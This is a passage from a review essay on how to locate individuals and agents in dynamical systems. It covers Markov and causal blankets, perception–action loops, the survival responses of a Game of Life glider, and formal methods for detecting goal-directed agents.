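Friston and his co-authors do not always identify the blanket with a physical surface. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020), Ensor Palacios, Friston and colleagues write that the blanket need not coincide with an organism's biophysical boundary. This avoids the charge of confusing the two, but it means we can't check whether a blanket has been identified correctly simply by comparing it with the skin. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, blankets serve only to redescribe systems that qualify as agents on other grounds, and having one does not make a system alive.

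### A test on dividing spots

Few researchers have checked whether something that looks like an organism has a Markov blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested simulated spots in a mixture of two reacting chemicals. The spots grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. He outlined each spot by the concentration of the other chemical, then compared the average concentration in its core with the average in a ring just outside. Across samples from 96,315 observations, the two averages shared about 0.11 bits of information.

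Knowing the flow of chemicals across the outline raised the information shared by the inside and outside to about 0.19 bits, whereas knowing a blanket would have brought it close to 0. The information rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. In the same way, two strangers' heights are unrelated, but if we know that one is 10 cm taller than the other, either height reveals the other. Knowing the concentrations at the outline brought the shared information closer to 0, but still left about 0.09 bits.

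When Pearson accounted for a thicker band around the spot, about as wide as the spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the core and what lay beyond the band. But he then drew circles of the same size in the gaps between spots, where there was no organism, and these had blankets too. Their blankets were thinner, at 16 pixels compared with 24 for the spots.

This is the best direct evidence that a statistical separation does not mark out an individual, because any patch of the mixture has one. However, it covers only one setting of one chemical model. Pearson also tested separation only at single moments, so the result does not rule out a thin blanket that uses histories. He had to outline the spots before testing them, so he did not use the blanket to find them.

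### Blankets made from histories

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, build the blanket out of the past. Their method starts with two processes, which we can call the system and the environment, and works in both directions:

1. Sort the environment's possible histories into groups. Two histories belong together if they give the same predictions for the system's next state, whatever the system's own history has been. The group that the actual history falls into is the sensory state.
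2. Sort the system's histories in the same way, by what they predict about the environment's next state. These groups are the active states.

This resembles sorting histories into causal states, except that each side's history has to predict the other side. For a weathervane, the sensory state is whatever in the wind's history helps predict where the vane will point next. The vane has only one active state because it has no effect on the wind.

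The method separates the two pairs of bits if we add some noise, so that each bit takes the wrong value one time in ten. In the swapping pair, the sensory state for *X* is the present value of *Y*, and the active state is the present value of *X*. In the self-copying pair, all of *Y*'s histories fall into one group, because none of them helps predict *X*. (Without noise, the previous value of *X* already reveals the present value of *Y* in the swapping pair, so *Y*'s history adds nothing.)

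Causal blankets do not require a steady state or assume that the present contains everything relevant to the future, so they avoid many of the objections to Friston's version. However, Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, so its existence is no evidence that either process is an individual. Someone must also decide which variables belong to each process before applying the method, so it can describe what passes between the processes but cannot find the boundary between them.

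### Letting the boundary move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leaving its surface destroy any pattern of interactions almost at once. Beck and Ramstead want to include flames and organisms that exchange matter with their surroundings. Like gliders, these individuals move from one set of variables to another. Their method, *dynamic Markov blanket detection*, also adds a rule to prefer, among the many possible blankets, the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

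The model's upper level has a few hidden variables that summarise the environment, the boundary and the inside of an object. The environment and the inside can influence each other only through the boundary. The lower level consists of the measured elements, such as particles or points along a fuse. At every moment, each element is labelled environment, boundary or inside, and its label determines which summary its measurements reflect. The labels can change, but an element can't pass from the environment to the inside without first belonging to the boundary.

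The labels and summaries are both unknown at first, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It uses its current summaries to work out the most probable labels, uses those labels to improve the summaries, and then updates the rules for how both change. It repeats these steps many times. Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times for each test and reported the run with the highest score, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

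They tried it on four simulated systems.

Newton's cradle is a desk toy in which five hanging balls pass momentum along a row. An earlier method with a fixed blanket always picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new method most often labelled the moving balls as the object, on whichever side they were, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. Balls became the boundary only briefly, during collisions, so the boundary contained no balls most of the time. The second most common result labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both results match ways people see the toy, but they identify different individuals.

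The burning-fuse data came from 200 simulated flames, with fuel, oxygen and temperature measured at 200 points along each fuse. The algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, its object disappeared. Some runs instead picked out the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower. The summary of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the summary of the flame's inside, which seemed to represent only heat.

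In the Lorenz attractor, a single point circles chaotically around one centre and then another. The algorithm labelled the point as object near one centre, environment near the other, and boundary in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase. The result is hard to see as the discovery of an individual, since there is nothing outside the point for it to be separate from.

In a simulation called Particle Lenia, scattered particles gather into a cell-like cluster, with a nucleus surrounded by a membrane that later grows rotating arms. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a membrane with arms, a loose nucleus and a tight one. Eight particles inside the membrane kept changing labels. The algorithm separated recognisable parts and stages, but it did not pick out the cell as one object, and it treated the membrane as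 a different object once the arms grew.

The flame is the strongest result because the object the method identifies moves along the fuse and disappears when the burning stops, without anyone marking where the flame is. But a method that identifies flames as objects does not meet Ramstead's own demand for a way to tell organisms from hurricanes.

### What the algorithm needs to know

Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for the user to choose a boundary, but the user still chooses the measurements, the maximum number of objects, the number of variables in each summary, and the number of different ways in which elements with the same label can behave. For the fuse, the environment needed more than one way of behaving, because burned and unburned fuse behave so differently. For the cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed only one for each object's inside and one for its boundary,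 to encourage objects that occupy a single region. The compact parts that the method found in the cell therefore depend partly on the settings.

They judged the results partly by how well these matched human intuition. That is reasonable for a flame, but the visitors to an exoplanet would have no such intuitions. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to product design and similarly notes that the algorithm returns whichever blanket the data support best, without indicating what that blanket should mean or do.

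Beck and Ramstead argue that a label is useful if it improves predictions, not that it reveals what ultimately exists. Knowing that a particle is a proton, for example, tells us how it will behave. But they warn that the current version of the algorithm is unreliable for prediction. It assumes that the summaries change linearly and treats any departure from linearity as noise. It also lets the labels change independently of the summaries, so once the data stop, it soon loses track of which elements belong to the object.

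## How can an agent be located in a perception–action loop?

An individual need not be an agent. A soap bubble holds together, but nobody would say it perceives or acts. Biehl treats agents as entities that perceive, act and pursue goals. The usual model of perception and action is the *perception–action loop*, in which an environment affects an agent through sensors and the agent affects the environment through actions.

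### The loop and what it takes for granted

The simplest perception–action loop is the model that Krakauer and colleagues use, with *M* in place of *S*. *M* is the agent's memory, meaning its whole internal state, and *E* is still the environment.

Biehl and Polani explain how to extract sensors and actions from these two variables. We sort the environment's states into groups, putting two states together if they have the same effect on the next memory state, whatever the memory is now. The group that the present state belongs to is the sensor value. Suppose a room can have thirty different temperatures, but a thermostat responds only to whether the room is above 20 degrees. Its sensor then has two values. Sorting the memory's states by their effect on the next environment state gives the actions in the same way. The full network has four routes from one step to the next:

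| Route | What it represents |
|---|---|
| M → next M | memory |
| E → sensor value → next M | perception |
| M → action → next E | action |
| E → next E | the environment's own changes |

Adding the sensors and actions makes explicit how *M* and *E* influence each other, without changing the probability of anything they do. Researchers have used the loop to define autonomy, decisions and *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent's actions could give it.

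Like causal blankets, the extraction works for any two processes that interact, so it can't show that either is an agent. If we swap the labels, the room becomes an agent that senses what the thermostat does and acts by changing its temperature. The modeller has to say which side is the agent. The modeller also has to choose variables that belong to the agent at every step and in every possible history, and as we saw, a glider has no such variables.

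### Entities first, actions second

Biehl and Polani work in the reverse order, starting with spatiotemporal patterns already identified as entities by another criterion, such as complete local integration, and then defining what it means for these entities to act or perceive.

Action is difficult to define here, because the rules of the system, with or without an element of chance, determine everything that happens. As Biehl points out, the laws of physics are the same where there is a human as where there is none, so nothing the human does can be an exception to them. An entity is also a finished pattern that already includes the results of whatever it did. Biehl and Polani therefore compare it with entities in other possible histories. An entity acts at step *t* if there is another entity, in another possible history, such that:

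- both entities occupy the same variables at *t*;
- everything outside them is in the same state at *t*;
- the two entities differ at *t* + 1.

The idea behind the definition is that people tend to call an event an action when they can't predict it from outside. A sunrise is not an action, because its causes are well understood. In the definition, the surroundings at *t* don't show which of the two entities is present, so an observer within them couldn't predict which future will follow.

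The entities may differ at *t* + 1 in their values or in which variables they occupy. By this definition, even a glider alone on a white grid can act. A glider heading in a different direction could occupy the same cells instead, with the same white surroundings, but one step later it would be in a different place.

Perception also requires a comparison:

1. Collect all the entities that have the same past as this one up to step *t* and still exist at *t* + 1.
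2. Sort them into *branches* according to what they are like at *t* + 1.
3. For every state of the surroundings that could accompany one of these entities at *t*, calculate the probability of each branch.
4. Group together the states of the surroundings that give the same probabilities. Each group is one perception.

An entity therefore perceives a difference in its surroundings if the difference affects what the entity is likely to become. Biehl and Polani do not distinguish perception from sensory input or experience, so every effect of the environment on the entity counts as perception.

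### A single bit that acts and perceives

The definitions are easiest to check when *M* and *E* are each one bit and every possible history of *M* counts as an entity. In the table, a fresh coin toss sets *E* at every step, except in the fourth row, where *E* never changes. An entity with only one perception can't distinguish anything in its surroundings.

| Rule for the next M | Does M act? | Number of perceptions |
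|---|---|---|
| M copies itself | yes | 1 |
| M copies an independent E | no | 2 |
| M becomes M XOR E | yes | 2 |
| M copies an E that always equals M | no | 1 |
| A separate coin toss sets M | yes | 1 |

Take the XOR rule, and suppose *M* is 1 and *E* is 0. In another possible history, *M* and *E* are both 0. One step later, *M* is 1 in the first history and 0 in the second, so *M* acts. To find its perceptions, we keep its past fixed and vary *E*. If *E* is 0, *M* stays at 1, and if *E* is 1, *M* becomes 0. The two values of *E* lead to different branches, so they are two perceptions.

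By treating every history of *M* as an entity, we have returned to the ordinary loop, where the agent occupies the same variable in every history. Biehl and Polani prove that actions then occur at step *t* if and only if H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) is above 0. In other words, the environment's present state must leave some uncertainty about what *M* does next. We can split this uncertainty into two parts:

H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) = A + H(Mₜ₊₁ | Mₜ, Eₜ)

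The first part is conditional self-prediction, and the second is randomness that nobody could predict from *M* and *E*. In a system without randomness, *M* can therefore act only if A is above 0.

These actions differ from actions in the loop, which are things that *M* does to *E*. *M* has no effect on *E* in any row of the table. By Biehl and Polani's definition, a bit that copies itself acts just by staying as it is. The definition captures independence from the surroundings, which an agent presumably needs, but does not require any influence on them.

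Biehl and Polani also say that their perceptions reduce to the loop's sensor values. The match is close but not exact, because a sensor value depends on how the environment would affect every possible memory state, while a perception depends only on how it can affect the current one. For example, if the next *M* is 1 only when *M* and *E* are both 1, the loop gives *M* a sensor with two values. But once *M* is 0, it stays at 0 whatever the value of *E*, so it has only one perception.

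An entity's own past can also reduce the number of perceptions. In the swapping pair, each bit has two perceptions at the first step. From the second step on, each bit's past determines the other bit's value, so only one state of the surroundings is possible and the bit has one perception.

### Where the definitions go wrong

The last row of the table shows that a random event counts as an action, because it is unpredictable from outside. Biehl and Polani acknowledge this problem and leave such cases to be excluded by the choice of entities or by a future definition of goals. Complete local integration excludes this one, because a series of independent coin tosses scores 0 and so is not an entity.

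An entity can also stop counting as acting because there is a good record of it. If *E* always holds a copy of a self-copying bit, each value of *E* allows only one value of *M*, so the bit no longer counts as acting. By the same reasoning, a person would never act if her surroundings contained a complete record of her brain. This seems wrong, since the record need not affect anything she does.

The definition of perception also requires the probabilities of the branches to add up to 1, so Biehl and Polani assume that two entities with the same past can't later differ within a single history. The entities that Biehl and colleagues found in the self-copying pair violate this assumption. The full three-step history of *X* and its first two steps are both entities, and they occur in the same history. They are identical through the second step, after which one continues and the other has ended.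 We could keep only some of the entities, but the choice would be arbitrary and the perceptions would depend on it. The criterion for finding entities therefore needs some change before it can be used with this definition of perception.

### What a glider can survive

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) had already worked out what a glider can perceive in roughly this sense. He took the idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living thing can "know" something in its surroundings only by changing in response to it and surviving.

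Beer counts the layer of white cells around the black ones as part of the glider. The glider has two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, and each comes in four orientations and two mirror images. An undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes. Twenty-four more cells surround it, so its immediate surroundings have 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible arrangements. Beer tried all of them on both shapes, with the rest of the grid white, and checked whether there was still a glider one step later.

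Nearly all of the arrangements are fatal: 99.57% destroy the wedge and 99.87% destroy the rocket. The survivable ones fall into six classes according to what the glider does next:

| Shape | Arrangements in the class | What the glider does |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | carries on as usual |
| Wedge | 21,112 | keeps its direction but stays a wedge |
| Wedge | 34,816 | reverses direction |
| Wedge | 8,192 | reverses direction and becomes its mirror image |
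| Rocket | 15,456 | carries on as usual |
| Rocket | 7,040 | turns by 90 degrees and stays a rocket |

Both shapes can survive only 1,148 arrangements, and these disturb neither shape. In total, at least one shape can survive 93,788 arrangements, while 16,683,428 are fatal to both. The glider's response therefore depends on its own state as well as its surroundings. For example, any arrangement that reverses a wedge destroys a rocket.

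Biehl and Polani describe their definition of perception as a formal version of Beer's analysis, extended to systems with randomness. In their terms, the wedge has four perceptions and the rocket has two. In both accounts, a glider cannot perceive fatal surroundings, because perceiving something requires existing at the next step. The accounts differ on action, for which Biehl and Polani require more than the glider's continued existence.

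Beer also explained why each class contains the arrangements it does. He wrote down what each cell of the next glider requires of its neighbours and solved for the surrounding cells. In the class of 8,192, seven surrounding cells must have particular values, eleven can have any value, and the remaining six together must form one of four patterns, which gives 2¹¹ × 4 arrangements. The classes follow entirely from what is required for the glider to remain a glider, and do not correspond to anything like food or predators.

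Two gliders can't communicate on an otherwise empty grid. Every response other than carrying on as usual requires black cells in at least two separate places around the glider, and a second glider touches it in only one. When two gliders overlap, each is either destroyed or continues as if the other were not there. Beer found a case in which two gliders changed each other's course and then travelled together, but it needed extra black cells nearby.

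Surviving one step also does not guarantee surviving the next. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives at first, only 4,458 leave a glider after two steps, 2,362 after five and 2,241 after more than ten, if the surroundings then follow the usual rule. Including the next ring of 32 cells would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ arrangements, so Beer could examine only a sample of those. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) later studied grids small enough to work out every response of both the glider and its environment, and derived all the possible "glider lives" from those responses.

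These counts are exact, but they depend on Beer's strict view of identity, which treats a glider that re-forms as a new one. He also knew what a glider was before he began. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul partly address this by deriving the glider's responses from its organisation, a network of 352 local processes with 5,912 links. They find that the cells that matter for a glider's survival change from one step to the next and include cells outside its boundary.

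### Tracing a movement to its causes

Beer's glider responds to its surroundings but has no separate parts for sensing and moving. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis and colleagues use a simulated agent with separate sensors and motors to ask where an agent ends and what causes its movements. The agent has to catch blocks that are 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those that are 4 or 5 wide, and it handles 97.7% of them correctly. Its 72 logic gates can also be described as two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements.

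A set of elements has a *causal border* if adding or removing any element would lower its integrated information. The sensors only send signals to the hidden elements, and the motors only receive them, so any set that includes a sensor or a motor has zero integrated information. The border therefore runs around the three hidden elements, which consist of 43 gates. By this definition, the sensors and motors belong to the environment.

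The border is in the same place in both descriptions, but the score is 0.213 for the three elements and 0.032 for their 43 gates. The weakest point is the same connection in each case, but among the gates, cutting it affects only the two gates it joins. One step of the larger elements covers four steps of the gates, so the same cut has time to change how the hidden elements affect one another.

A coarse description could also have a border that the detailed one lacks. If some smaller group of gates scored more than 0.032, the detailed border would go around that group instead, according to integrated information theory. The three hidden elements could still form the best set in the coarse description. Albantakis and colleagues couldn't test every smaller group or every level of detail, so they do not know whether this happens here.

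To find the cause of a movement, one looks for the part of the previous state that the movement most strongly indicates. Moving left means that the first motor is on and the second is off. Each motor is an AND gate, which is on only if both its inputs were on. Knowing that the first gate is on raises the probability that both its inputs were on from ¼ to 1, a gain of 2 bits. Knowing that the second gate is off raises the probability that a particular one of its inputs was off from ½ to ⅔, a gain of about 0.42 bits.

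So each motor's state has a cause among the gates, but their combination does not, because the two AND gates have no inputs in common. In the coarse description the motors do share inputs, and the combination has its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits. That cause is one sensor being off, one hidden element being off and another hidden element being on. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the coarse description explains the action as a whole.

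One objection is that this compares four steps of the gates with one. Albantakis and colleagues also traced the causes of the causes back through the gates for 31 steps. These causes led back from the motors to the gates that carry the hidden elements' outputs, where causal strength peaked every four steps. The detailed description therefore seems to contain a common origin for the two motor states, but further back. The coarse description makes that origin much easier to find, which is useful, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the gates contain no explanation.

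In this result, the agent is also only part of the action's cause. Another part is a sensor, which lies outside the border.

### Starting from a known interface

Several papers from 2026 assume that the agent has already been separated from its environment and examine what we can then learn.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, begin with two lists, one of possible actions and one of possible observations. They then distinguish three things that a model might predict:

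- An *environment model* predicts observations for any sequence of actions.
- An *agent model* predicts actions for any sequence of observations.
- A *joint model* predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when the two interact.

Each model groups histories that lead to the same predictions, and the groups are its states. Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which the three models have very different states. The environment contains one hidden bit. One action resets it with a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If a reading is wrong one time in ten, a single reading of 1 after a reset makes it 90% likely that the bit is 1. Without another reset, a second reading of 1 raises this to about 98.8%, and a third to about 99.9%. An agent that never resets the bit could pass through infinitely many such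 probabilities, so a complete environment model needs infinitely many states.

Now suppose the agent always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice. It never gets more than three readings in a row, so only finitely many probabilities can occur, and the joint model has finitely many states. The agent model also has finitely many states, because the agent has only three memory states.

The visitors to an exoplanet who could only watch the environment and its inhabitants interact could learn the joint model. That would tell them how the environment responds to what the inhabitants actually do, but not how it would respond to other actions. Baltieri and colleagues raise the same issue for researchers who interpret AI systems, who need to know which of the three processes a system's internal state represents before calling it a belief.

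In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) treat the agent's boundary as part of the experiment's design. They intervene by flipping single cells on either side of it and compare the results with an undisturbed run. This gives three measures: how far changes spread outwards from the agent, how far they spread inwards, and how well the agent retains a change while the environment is held to its undisturbed course.

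They applied these measures to a ring of 210 cells in which ten cells, the supposed agent, followed one rule and the other 200 followed another. They tested 2,000 pairs of rules. On a combined score, outward influence dominated in 725 pairs, inward influence dominated in 900, and the other 375 scored zero.

None of this shows that the ten cells do anything useful. LuValle and colleagues illustrate the problem with two controllers that must match a random signal. Both sense the signal equally well and pass on the same amount of information, but the second reverses its response, so the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. They also prove that, if there is no other route from the signal to the response, success at this task requires information to pass through every link from sensing to acting. A success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits at each link. Information must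 therefore flow through a candidate agent for this kind of control, but measuring how much flows can't distinguish a good controller from one that always does the opposite.

The choice of boundary also affects the measures. For one pair of rules, inward influence dominated when the agent was six cells wide, but outward influence dominated at twenty cells. Widening the agent also switched the added cells to the agent's rule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of redrawing the boundary. LuValle and colleagues suggest that future work should check whether results hold across several plausible boundaries. Such a check could become a test of individuality, but they have not yet carried it out.

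### An agent between levels of description

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that the perception–action loop is symmetric. If the agent and its environment are both just processes that respond to each other, nothing in the model explains why one of them is an agent. They also think the loop can't explain how an action begins, since every state of the agent has earlier causes in both the agent and the environment.

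Ohmura and colleagues draw the agent's boundary between levels of description. The lower level contains the physical quantities of the body and the environment together, and several agents can share it. The upper level contains an agent's own rule for changing its targets, which are equations that the lower level should satisfy. For example, if the brain contains two networks, *X* and *Y*, the target might be that applying *X* and then *Y* gives the same result as applying *Y* and then *X*. The difference between the two results is an error, and feedback at the lower level adjusts the networks to reduce it. When the upper level selects a different equation, the error changes and the physical quantities start to change. Ohmura and colleagues regard that selection as the start of an action, and they identify the rule that makes the selection with the "I".

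This breaks the symmetry, because the upper level selects equations and the lower level can only adjust toward satisfying them. But it doesn't help locate an agent's boundary, since a robot and the room around it are both on the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of how a system determines its own boundary.

The boundary that Ohmura and colleagues draw also depends on a choice of variables. They prove that if the lower level determines everything at the upper level, the upper level has no influence of its own. This result doesn't apply to their list of selected equations because they don't include the list among the lower-level quantities. But a physical system has to store that list somewhere, such as in synapses or computer memory. If we include the stored list in the lower-level description, the rule that changes it becomes part of the lower level's dynamics,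 and the upper level no longer has any influence of its own. Like the modeller who labels one side of the loop *M*, Ohmura and colleagues have to decide which variables belong to the agent before their model can describe what it does.

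## Can goals reveal where an agent is?

A boundary isn't enough to make something an agent. A soap bubble has a boundary and even seems to have a preferred shape, since it springs back into a sphere when gently dented. But surface tension explains this, and few people would say that the bubble wants to be round. Perception and action, as Biehl and Polani define them, aren't enough either, because a random event can count as an action.

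Biehl does not restrict what an agent's goals can be, and he counts bacteria and all other living things as agents. To find agents by their goals, we need a way to tell whether something has a goal.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a designed plug, but the rock is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The soap bubble is not an agent either, because it would still form a sphere if being round made it burst.

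Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right (*D*), but the floor is icy, so its new position (*X*) matches its decision only 75% of the time, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Finding it gives the mouse a utility (*U*) of 1. Deciding to go right finds the cheese 70% of the time, and deciding to go left finds it 30% of the time. If the mouse instead slipped 75% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned this would decide to go left.

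Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes a variable, and the mouse can't plan for it. Changing the ice in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it. The algorithm uses both kinds of experiment:

1. Take two variables or mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. Repeat for every pair. The mouse's policy turns out to respond to both the ice and the location of the cheese.
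2. For each response of this kind, check whether it is for the sake of something further on. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. Utility has no further effects to remove, so it matters for its own sake.
3. Check whether the response depends on what the action achieves. If the mouse's decision no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well.
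4. If a response passes both checks, label the variable that responds a decision and the one it responds to a utility. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

The algorithm classifies *D* as a decision, *U* as a utility and *X* as neither. The experiments show that the mouse's goal is the cheese, not the right-hand square, although the algorithm's input did not label the decision variable. Neither the self-copying pair nor the swapping pair contains an agent, because each bit follows the same rule regardless of what its value affects.

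Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the correct labels under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities are linked to one another and separate from those of other agents.
- Agents choose the best available policy after any change to the mechanisms.
- They choose between equally good policies in a fixed order.
- Only decisions respond in the way that the second and third steps test for.
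- Experimenters can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like.

Real mice learn slowly and make mistakes, and nobody could run every experiment the last assumption requires. The fourth assumption comes close to assuming the definition, since it rules out anything that adapts to consequences without being an agent. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm can recover agents from a system that fits the definition, but not that the definition is right.

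Kenton and colleagues also show what happens when the first assumption fails. If a robot and a human share a goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent. That seems wrong for the robot and the human, but it might be right for ants in a colony. In another example, an agent can affect its own utility only by influencing what a second agent decides, and the algorithm fails to detect the first agent.

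Surprisingly, the definition also implies that some systems are agents only when considered together with the process that produced them. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the trained program usually is not. By this reasoning, an insect with a fixed reflex is not an agent by itself, but the insect together with the natural selection that produced the reflex might be.

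The method needs a list of variables and a way to set each variable and its mechanism so that any agent present can learn about the change. It also doesn't draw a boundary around a body. In the mouse example, the agent consists of a decision and a utility.

### Comparing two ways to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished different ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which of these two stances to use.

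The argument starts with three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone better than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a program that plays games. Part of the Go program AlphaGo plays well just by reacting to the board. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

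The calculation gives equal initial probabilities to two hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* pursues a goal, with some rate of error. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the observed moves, averaged over all the rules or all the goals under consideration. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

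Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower values mean better predictions.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | More probable |
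|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change. With a single fixed goal, its loss as an agent would be 92.14, and it would count as a device. The random triangle has a 92% probability of being a device, but neither description predicts it well, so "device" may mean only that the agent description fits slightly worse.

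The result also depends on which goals and rules are considered. "Stay next to a wall" was not one of the four goals, so the wall-following triangle could not be identified as an agent with that goal. We could in principle consider every rule that a computer can follow and give shorter programs more weight. One of those programs would work out the best action for any goal, so the description of an agent as a device would never need to be longer than that program plus the description of the goal. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the time spent planning isn't counted against the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals less initial weight, and whether a borderline case counts as an agent will depend on how much less.

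Kenton and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that when a system makes just one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. These are good objections, but Orseau and colleagues' method requires only observation, so the visitors to an exoplanet could use it on a creature whose surroundings they can't change. They would have to identify the creature first, though, because the method assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs.

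### Several beliefs and goals for the same behaviour

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) examines when we can treat a physical system's states as beliefs. The interpretation must stay consistent over time. If the current state stands for a belief, the state after a new input must stand for that belief updated by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a counter goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. We can interpret it as believing that the coin lands on one side nine times in ten, and trying to find out which side. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads-favouring coin by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so a count of 3 stands for odds of 729 to 1. We could equally interpret the counter as believing that the coin lands on one side only six times in ten, in which case a count of 3 stands for odds of about 3.4 to 1.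 Both interpretations remain consistent forever, and nothing inside the counter gives us a reason to prefer one of them.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals by using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are problems of choosing actions without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's states fit beliefs about what it can't see, and whether its actions are the best given those beliefs and a goal. They propose this consistency check as an alternative to comparing predictions.

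*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) attributes beliefs and goals to a system using only its behaviour, not its internal states. The paper describes a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She invents an environment for it, including a success signal that the system can't see, and checks whether the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success. If it does, she may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting that success. The invented environment need not resemble the real one.

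Every system passes this test for some environment, such as one where success is impossible and all behaviours are therefore equally good. For any system without randomness, the theorist can also invent an environment in which its actual behaviour is the only best one, because any deviation would make success impossible. Even a stone can therefore be interpreted as believing that it must behave exactly as it does to succeed. Random behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours, which must all do equally well if the mixture is optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the proofs.

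One system can have several interpretations because its actions depend on beliefs and goals together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, action B would bring its first. Since one success is enough, the best choice is B. This behaviour fits a system that is now sure it failed, but it also fits one that thinks it probably succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again.

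McGregor and colleagues consider these results a challenge for tests based on behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. If every system is the best possible at something, being the best at something can't distinguish agents from other systems. But Orseau and colleagues also consider how probable each goal is beforehand. The stone's strange belief has to include a description of everything a stone does, so a method that favours short descriptions would give it very little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank interpretations, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

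The framework takes the inputs and outputs as given, so it can't show which side of a perception–action loop is the agent. Ohmura and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that predicting behaviour from outside does not explain what causes it, and that the interpretation may vary with the observer. McGregor and colleagues agree that the interpretation varies and consider this a strength. They take no position on whether a system that behaves like an agent really is one.

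### Starting with the whole system

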